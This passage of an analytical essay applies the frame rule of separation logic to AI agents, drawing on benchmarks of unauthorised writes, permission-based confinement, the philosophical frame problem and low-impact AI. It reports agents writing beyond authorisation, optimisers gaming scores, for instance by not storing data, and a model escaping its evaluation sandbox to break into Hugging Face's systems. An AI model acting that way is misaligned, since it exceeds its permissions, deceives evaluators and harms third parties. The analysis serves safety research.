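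In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a fault. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system contains an open ticket about the same fault. The request authorises only a reply to the client. Four of the eleven models replied and then added a comment to the ticket. They could not have done so without the ticket, so adding it to the agent's world led these models to change it.

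A helpful assistant might do the same, and where to draw the line is partly a convention. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

Each model attempted each task once, which gives 2,211 runs. Of these, 15.2 per cent contained an unauthorised write. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Developers have since released successors to these models, so current rates may differ.

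Among the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent (252 runs) contained an unauthorised write. Of these, 192 came from the 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails fit the user's description, and the agent should ask before it writes anything. All runs of these tasks count as successful because the tasks have no goal that an agent could fail to meet. On the other 156 tasks, the rate among successful runs is 4.1 per cent.

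SABENCH also sorts its tasks by what surrounds the record the user means. The table shows the share of runs with an unauthorised write. The last column is calculated from the published rates and task counts.

| Surroundings | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (few connected records) | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Externally reachable (recipients outside the organisation) | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
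| Cross-tool (linked records in another tool) | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Dependent (part of a series, an email thread or a group of tickets) | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |

Agents seem to make about twice as many unauthorised writes when the records are connected, but the last column shows that this difference disappears once we leave out the ambiguous tasks. This supports the caution in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which calls the difference an association and not a causal effect.

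The ambiguous tasks show one way extra records can matter. "Alice's Q3 Plan email" identifies a message when only one in the inbox fits, but it becomes ambiguous once a second fits. The agent then needs to ask a question, even though the instruction and the first message haven't changed. This kind of description depends on the whole inbox because it works only if nothing else there fits it. A memory cell's address and a record's identification number don't depend on what else is stored. An employee who clicks on the budget review before giving her instruction removes one source of dependence on the rest of the calendar.

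SABENCH doesn't test the frame property, because it compares different tasks in different surroundings instead of running the same task with and without extra records. It also puts the whole initial state into the model's prompt, so the agent sees every record, whereas an agent in a real office sees only what its tools return.

### Comparing the world before and after

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four online services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them. They check for side effects by comparing the database before and after each run to find every record that the agent added, deleted or changed, rather than by looking at its individual actions. Each change must be one that the task calls for or affect only a field marked to be ignored, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task, however much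 of the work the agent did correctly.

For a world that consists of one database, this tests whether the frame is unchanged at the end. The best of the nine models, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76 per cent of the tasks when it had no documentation for the services. The other 24 per cent include tasks that the agent failed to finish, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often agents disturbed the frame.

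Such a comparison misses some departures from locality. An agent may create an event and delete it before the second copy is saved. SABENCH would catch this, because it examines every write. Neither method penalises an agent for reading records it had no reason to open. Pysklo and colleagues also leave notifications out of their copies on the grounds that the agent can't see them, even though the guests of a cancelled meeting can. Since each task has one starting state, a clean result doesn't show that the agent would have done the same if other records had been present.

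They did vary the amount of irrelevant documentation in the prompt. Some runs included documentation only for the service that the agent needed, and others included it for all four services. On Linear, a project-tracking service, the relevant documentation raised the models' average score by 1.7 points compared with having none, while the full set lowered it by 4.0 points. One model, gpt-oss-120b, gained 2.1 points with the relevant documentation but lost 14.9 with the full set. On Google Calendar, however, the extra documentation made almost no difference on average, and the overall pass rate rose by about 7 points in both conditions. Irrelevant text therefore seems to affect some models on some tasks, but the evidence for a general effect is weak.

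### A direct test

A direct test of the frame property would keep the task and the instruction fixed and add only unrelated records. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does part of this by putting distracting files into the workspaces of tasks reconstructed from real user sessions. It found that some combinations of model and surrounding program handled the distractions much better than others. But its noisy workspaces also contain noisy data, and its scores reflect the quality of the requested work, not extra writes.

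*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) makes harmless additions to the description of a simulated household. It adds objects such as a dusty bowl or a cracked mug, and gives an object its own number if the room already contains one of that type. For an office, the equivalent would be records that share no people, times or links with the target, don't match the user's description and contain no requests.

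*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares results by their end states, so an agent may take different steps after an irrelevant change as long as it still reaches an equivalent end state. Gupta reworded the instruction or added irrelevant remarks to it, but did not change the agent's surroundings. With these changes, the success rate of agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent.

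Combining these parts, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent many times on a small calendar, and record the outcomes and any unauthorised writes.
2. Add unrelated entries and run it equally often with the same instruction.
3. Estimate ε from how often the agent changed an added entry, and δ from how much the outcomes on the original entries shifted.
4. Repeat with more entries, and with entries that look more like the target.

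Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If unauthorised writes rose from 4 to 6 per cent, a tester would need about 1,900 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of finding the rise at the usual significance level. The result would also hold only for the kinds of records the tester had added, so a test with harmless appointments would provide little evidence about how the agent responds to an entry whose title contains an instruction to it.

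### Footprints from permissions

Confinement limits what an agent can affect by limiting what it can reach, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. If nobody knows how an agent will behave, the only sound footprint is everything its permissions let it reach, because it might use any of them. The reachability-based frame rule for unverified code uses the same idea, with pointers in place of permissions. Reach includes indirect routes, so if an agent can read a password or start a second agent, its footprint also contains whatever the password opens or the second agent can touch.

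Suppose that an agent has permission to change the budget review and no other entry. Then this triple is true whatever the model outputs, provided nobody else edits the calendar:

{review ↦ − * planning ↦ Friday 10 am} c {review ↦ − * planning ↦ Friday 10 am}.

The planning meeting is safe, but the triple allows the agent to move the review to three in the morning. Confinement provides a frame without any evidence about how the agent behaves, so it can't show that the agent will do its job.

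The table shows how narrower permissions shrink the agent's footprint and what they stop it from doing. The entries are for an agent that can't grant itself more permissions.

| Permission | What the agent may change | Is Friday's planning meeting in the frame? | Work that this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the team calendar | Every entry | No | None within the calendar |
| Edit this Thursday's entries | Every entry on that day | Yes | Moving the review to another day |
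| Edit this week's budget review | Its time, room and guest list | Yes | Moving another meeting out of the way |
| Change the start time of this week's review | One time | Yes | Booking a larger room, moving the whole series |
| Suggest a new time | Nothing until a person approves | Yes | Finishing the task alone |

If three o'clock is taken, an agent that can edit only the review has to report back or choose another hour. An agent with access to the whole calendar could instead move a less important meeting, which the employee might welcome or strongly object to. An operator can reduce this trade-off by granting permissions for each task rather than once for all tasks. But then somebody has to work out from the request which records the agent will need, and when the request is ambiguous, this is as hard as the task itself.

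The design of the tools also matters. SABENCH's calendar has separate actions for changing one meeting and changing a whole series. An agent with only the single-meeting action can't move every future budget review by mistake.

Limiting what an agent can read provides the other half of locality. If the agent can read only Thursday's entries, Friday's can't influence it, because the model receives the same text whatever they contain. An operator who wants a test result to carry over to real use therefore doesn't have to test the agent on ever larger calendars, as long as the agent's access stays as limited as it was in the test. The test still has to cover the different entries Thursday may contain.

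An instruction in the prompt can make unauthorised writes less common, but it doesn't prevent them. In a further experiment on 115 of the SABENCH tasks, three models received an instruction to ask before writing to outsiders or to a record that the user hadn't named. The share of runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but 5 to 12 per cent of runs still contained one, and the share that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Yue's instruction not to act was also only text. If her agent had had permission to read her email but not to delete it, it couldn't have deleted any even after losing the instruction.

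Fixed permissions can't express a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) place a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against written rules and blocks the ones that break them. One rule lets an airline's agent cancel a reservation only after a tool has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. On 207 tasks with four models, every run followed the rules, compared with 93 per cent for the best alternative method. As with Sterling's meta-agent, the guarantee covers only the rules as written. He and colleagues had a language model draft them from the company's policies and then checked them by hand.

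A footprint based on permissions is only as reliable as the barrier that enforces them, and the isolation that AI laboratories assumed in some 2026 evaluations did not hold. Even a perfect barrier limits only what the agent itself can do. If the agent can send messages, it may email the organiser of the planning meeting, who has permission to move the meeting.

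## The argument that causal reach defeats footprints

Such indirect effects suggest a general argument that actions in the open world never have footprints worth specifying:

1. The frame rule is sound for an action only if the action leaves every possible frame unchanged.
2. Every action in the open world changes something outside any footprint short of the whole state.
3. No weaker condition gives a comparable guarantee.

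So no useful footprint is sound. The word "useful" is needed because the whole state is always a sound footprint, but it leaves nothing for the frame.

### Which frames have to survive

Premise 1 is true if r in the frame rule can be any set of states. The converse proof showed this by choosing an r that is true of only one state. With a less expressive assertion language, the premise is false, because a command may then change the frame in ways that no assertion can express.

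The same difficulty can arise inside a computer. *Views* (Dinsdale-Young, Birkedal and colleagues, 2013) builds separation logic from states in which each program's part records the value of every cell and marks the cells that the program owns. Two parts combine if they agree on all the values and no cell has two owners. Suppose program A owns cell 10, which contains 3. Program B doesn't own the cell, but B's part still records its value. If A had to preserve every assertion about B's part, A could not write 4 into cell 10, and in general no program could change anything.

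They solve this by requiring commands to preserve only stable assertions. An assertion is stable if it stays true whatever happens to the cells that its program doesn't own. B's assertion about cell 10 is unstable, so A may make it false. With this restriction, the construction gives ordinary separation logic again. Premise 1 applies the unrestricted requirement to agents, so they would have to preserve unstable assertions too.

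The Views framework generalises this idea. A view combines knowledge about the state with rights to change it. A triple {p} c {q} for a basic command is sound if, for every view r, c takes each state that fits p * r only to states that fit q * r. Here r ranges only over views, and the logic's designer decides which views exist.

In a simple type system, for example, a view records only what kind of value each variable has. Suppose x and y are aliases for a cell, and the view of y is "y is the address of a cell with some value in it". Writing 4 through x changes the value a program will read through y, as in the case where the rule of constancy failed. But the view of y is still correct, so the frame rule is sound here because the knowledge is separate, even though the underlying memory is shared.

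The framework also has a generalised frame rule:

From {p} c {q}, infer {f(p)} c {f(q)}.

Here f is a function on views, and the rule requires that any basic step that soundly takes p to q also soundly takes f(p) to f(q). One such function adds "* r" to a condition. Others don't correspond to any part of the state, so *Frame problems and frame properties* describes the frame in this rule as an abstract piece of knowledge that the program doesn't violate.

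Such knowledge can include assumptions about what others will do. In the rely-guarantee method, which Dinsdale-Young and colleagues use to motivate the generalised rule, each program's specification lists the changes it tolerates from others and the changes it may make. Two programs can run together if each tolerates everything the other may do. If the agents in an office may move meetings but not delete them, the assertion "there is a planning meeting" is stable, but "the planning meeting is at ten" is not.

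A frame rule for agents can restrict r in the same spirit. Let K be a listed class of assertions, such as all those of the form "meeting m starts at time t". The restricted rule is:

If {p} c {q} holds, r is in K, and c respects K, then {p * r} c {q * r} holds.

A command c respects K if, whenever c is safe on σ₀ and a separate state σ₁ satisfies some r in K, c is also safe on σ₀ • σ₁ and every outcome of c on σ₀ • σ₁ consists of an outcome of c on σ₀ and a separate state that still satisfies r. The proof follows the four steps for the original rule, with "still satisfies r" in place of "is unchanged".

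Suppose a calendar stamps every entry with the time of the calendar's latest change. Moving the budget review then alters the record of the planning meeting, so the move is not local. The move can still respect K, because the planning meeting's start time does not change. Unlike the approximate frame rule, the restricted rule composes without loss.

A restriction can also be too severe. Dinsdale-Young and colleagues point out that if no state fitted any view, every triple would be sound but none would describe an actual run. Premise 1 is therefore false for the restricted rule, but the rule's usefulness depends on the list K.

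### What counts as a change

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) starts from a claim close to premise 2, that everything an AI does or doesn't do physically has at least a probabilistic impact on all possible futures. Whether this makes premise 2 true depends on which properties are considered, how large a change has to be to count, and how long one waits. The table applies different choices of these criteria to the same action, moving the budget review.

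| Properties that count | Smallest change that counts | Time since the call | Has anything outside the footprint changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of other meetings | Any | One second | Not unless another program reacts at once |
| Times of other meetings | Any | One week | Perhaps, if a colleague has reacted |
| Positions of air molecules | Any | A hundredth of a second | Yes, but nothing more than 3,000 kilometres away |
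| Positions of air molecules | Any | One month | Yes, probably all over the world |
| Number of wet days this season | More than the normal variation | Three months | Almost certainly not |

The speed of light sets the limit of 3,000 kilometres, and there is no limit if the vocabulary includes relational properties like being a fridgeon.

Using premise 2 against an office agent requires it to be true of properties that people in the office care about. The movement of air molecules is no evidence of that. The second row gives evidence, because people do rearrange their meetings when they see that another has moved, but such effects have to be established case by case. A private draft that nobody reads may have no effect on any other meeting over any period that anyone would check.

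### Fodor's robot and the spoon

Even if an action leaves most of what matters unchanged, somebody has to know which things those are. This problem is central to the broader version of the frame problem that philosophers developed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan illustrates it with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and must update the cup's location in its database of facts. The temperature of the room and the position of the teapot are unaffected, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

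Checking every fact would take too long for a robot that knew as much as a person. Many AI programs instead use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts the action is about and leave the rest as they are, so this robot would overlook the spoon. Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could ever know it had finished revising its beliefs, a question he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

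It is hard to consider only the relevant facts, because relevance depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters instead. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because recognising which task or context one is in also requires picking out relevant features. Fodor went further with his holism, holding that anything could be relevant to the consequences of an action, so no one can set limits in advance.

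The opposing argument relies on what Shanahan calls the common-sense law of inertia, the presumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Moving an object doesn't normally change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. A reasoner who hadn't thought of the paint was still right to use the presumption elsewhere. Logicians have found workable ways to formalise the presumption, and Shanahan regards the technical frame problem as more or less solved. People also miss consequences, as novice chess players do, so a robot that sometimes misses them need not be irrational. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where the robot should draw the line.

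He also attacked the reason for presuming inertia, which is that most things don't change when somebody acts. A bomb changes most properties of most objects in a room. More seriously, "most properties" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which properties count, and fridgeons show how much depends on that choice. Shanahan accepts that presuming inertia is justified only with the right choice of objects and properties. He compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, in which something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't determine from the evidence alone whether to expect green or blue emeralds after that date.

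Neither side of this dispute establishes premise 2. Even if anything could be relevant, it doesn't follow that something outside the footprint always changes. Holism is still a problem for the restricted frame rule, because somebody has to write the list K without knowing what will matter.

Separation logic has an answer to Hamlet's problem, but the robot gets no error signal when it forgets the spoon. In separation logic, if a precondition leaves out a cell that the command touches, the triple is false and the proof fails, so the programmer learns that something is missing.

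### Programs are local only in a model

Premise 2 seems to prove too much, because it is true of every program. Running any program warms the machine and draws current, yet programmers use the frame rule successfully. The rule is sound relative to a model of memory, so it might also be sound for agents relative to a model of an office.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a proof can fail to carry over to the real world. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and the one the proof assumes. A proof shows only that a program meets the written requirements in the assumed environment, so it closes neither gap. Adding detail to the model doesn't help in general, because the proof still can't show that the larger model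 includes everything important.

Both gaps can close when the claim is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only goal is the correct sum, modulo 256, for each of the 65,536 possible pairs, the requirement can state this exactly and the model can contain every case. The guarantee then covers the sum but not the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour at high temperatures.

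A defender of the argument can reply that engineers make memory fit its model, as the defences against Rowhammer show, but nobody redesigns suppliers and colleagues to fit a specification. The world also changes after the model is finished, and Krentsel and colleagues note that deploying a program may change how people behave.

This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Databases enforce permissions, banks refuse payments from empty accounts and courts enforce contracts, so something does keep parts of an office in line with a model. Elsewhere, a company can at least check its assumptions while the agent works. Krentsel and colleagues propose monitors that test each important assumption and trigger a prepared response, such as halting a release, when one fails. If an agent's specification assumes that no program pays invoices from a certain folder, a monitor could stop the agent as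 soon as such a program appeared. However, monitors cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and some failures become visible only after the damage is done.

### Four weaker conditions

Premise 3 claims that nothing weaker than locality gives a comparable guarantee. The table compares four candidates.

| Condition | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | A list of properties, and a check that each action preserves them | Any fact that is not on the list |
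| Tolerance | Measurable quantities, and a bound on how much each action changes them | Exactness, so someone has to add up the errors |
| Time limit | A known limit on how fast effects spread | Everything that happens later |
| Confinement | A barrier that holds, including against indirect routes | Work that needs wider access, and control over what other people do in response |

The conditions can be combined. A specification for a heater might guarantee nothing about the storeroom except that its temperature stays within 0.05 degrees for an hour. This guarantee is much easier to meet than one about every property for all time, but it has the limitations of all three conditions.

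The main drawback of a fixed vocabulary is that the frame must be known beforehand. With the original rule, a programmer can verify a procedure for deleting trees today, and someone else can use it next year beside data that nobody had thought of when the proof was written. This works because the frame doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof holds for every frame. With the restricted rule, someone has to show that the procedure respects K, which they can't do until K exists. If an insurer checks its agent against a list of properties in March and adds "the customer is still insured" in June, the March check provides no guarantee about the new property.

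Each addition to the list requires a new check of every action, so the frame problem has come back as a problem of verification.

Listing kinds of property instead of individual facts reduces the work, since "meeting m starts at time t" also covers meetings that nobody has arranged yet. Confinement reduces it further, because anything the agent can't reach, directly or through anyone else, doesn't need to be listed. The rule that Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved similarly protects unreachable memory from any code.

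Premise 3 is therefore true if a comparable guarantee must be exact and must cover unanticipated facts about parts of the world that the agent can affect. But an employer who asks whether the agent will disturb Friday's meetings needs a much weaker guarantee, and the premise is false for such questions.

### Agents that gain from unlisted effects

An unlisted property may be safe enough if actions rarely affect it by accident. But AI agents often search for the plan that scores best, and the accident rate is then a poor guide to how often they will affect the property. Suppose 1,000 plans would complete a task, and ten of them are faster than the rest because they damage something nobody listed. An agent that picks the fastest plan does the damage every time, while one that picks a plan at random does it in 1 per cent of runs.

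Krentsel and colleagues report a case of this kind. An optimising agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's version kept only the number that generated the pattern and recomputed each value on request. It was about six times as fast as before and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store anyone's data. The requirements didn't include storing data, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to specify it either.

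Their other example is a program that spreads work among a language model's specialised parts, called experts. An optimiser improved the balance score by sending no work to some experts, because the score didn't require every expert to receive some.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from environments that leave constraints implicit, while noting that the two overlap. A fact missing from K is an implicit constraint, and the usual remedy is to make it explicit. That rules out plans that damage this one property, but the search then picks the best remaining plan, which may damage another. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they work from the same list, because they are likely to miss the same things.

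An agent that completes its task can also cause harm without such a gain. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes an innocent task but also causes unintended harm, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Like the unauthorised writes in SABENCH, these harms may simply be mistakes. They are still hard to catch, because a user who sees a finished task has little reason to look for damage.

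Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that optimisation inevitably leads agents to neglect unlisted properties. In their theoretical model, an agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation measures only some of them. If the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured dimensions than its employer would want, and generally puts in less.

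They also derive how this worsens as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If 20 per cent of pairs interact, 10 tools have at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools have at least 1,090. An evaluation with one check per tool covers at most 53 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9 per cent with 100. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

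That conclusion depends on the share of interacting pairs staying constant, which seems doubtful. Wang and Huang argue that tools that never interacted would be of no use together. This rules out a share of zero, but the share could still fall as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacts with only ten others, however many there are, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluation can keep up. Giving tools separate footprints is one way to limit their interactions. The model also covers only neglect, not agents that gain by destroying something, because quality in it can't fall below zero.

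Optimisation weakens tolerances too. Suppose an agent may round each of a million accounts up or down by one cent. If it does so at random, most of the changes cancel and the net change is typically about $10. If it always rounds in its employer's favour, the employer gains $10,000, though no account has changed by more than the tolerance. A time limit has a similar weakness, because a limit that covers only the next hour gives the agent no reason to avoid damage that starts later.

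Confinement is the best defence here, since it doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. But an optimising agent may have a reason to look for ways out. In July 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to its sandbox. The model reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Krentsel and colleagues quote a forensic analysis that called this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

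They also describe three runs, out of 141,006 that reviewers examined, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had said there was no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment, and the models treated the systems as part of the exercise. A barrier can therefore be missing without anyone noticing, which is a different problem from an agent breaking through one. Krentsel and colleagues say that blocking outgoing connections would have contained both incidents.

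### Defining low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to make even a very powerful AI safe without listing everything it must leave alone. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its score for the task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The score u has an upper limit, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

R compares the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never was. These worlds differ in the positions of countless particles, so R can't count every difference. It can't count every important difference either. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want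 to call this a high impact, because any small thing could have decided such an election. They accept that everything has side effects in the broad sense, but they want R to count only those that someone could have predicted.

Their first proposal describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all of them, X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off, then

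R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

taken over all combinations V.

The quantities in this fixed vocabulary, such as the brightness of the South Pole, don't have to matter to anyone. They serve as tripwires, in the hope that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing at least one of them. This is a better defence against an optimiser than a list of valued things, because a harmful plan has to avoid all the tripwires at once. But it works only for very large effects. An AI could take $10,000 from each of a million bank accounts without changing the air pressure in Dhaka.

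The formula also misses some large effects. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to be any of a million combinations, and with the AI it is equally likely to be any of a million different ones. The AI is then certain to change the outcome, but the probability of each combination changes by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Adding up the differences instead of taking the maximum would fix this. The maximum does detect an AI that steers the world towards one particular outcome, which is the danger that worries Armstrong and Levinstein most. They mention that other versions of the formula could also work.

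They also consider measuring how much the news that the AI is on would matter to a wide range of possible goals. Another possible measure is how hard it would be to detect, decades later, that the AI had ever been on. If we could find no evidence today of whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact.

An AI with a low enough impact may be useless. One could start with a penalty weight μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI starts to work. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

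They suggest a way around this, using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI computes the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser and another computes the vertical one. Each evaluates its impact only for the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving a correct coordinate has little impact and each AI does so. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is active. It also relies on the fact that several AIs may have a large impact together even if each has a small one alone, which they list elsewhere as a danger.

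Goodman's puzzle reappears when Armstrong and Levinstein try to extend the method to AIs that can observe each other. An AI would have to learn a concept of low impact from cases in which the other AI is off and apply it when the other is on. The concept "nothing happens if it is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits all the cases the AI has learned from. Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such artificial concepts.

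The review *Low impact agency* (2023) still found many theoretical and practical problems in defining low impact, let alone implementing it. Later methods often measure what an agent could still do instead of what it has changed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism* generalises attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Someone still has to choose the scoring function, and effects it doesn't register don't count towards the penalty.
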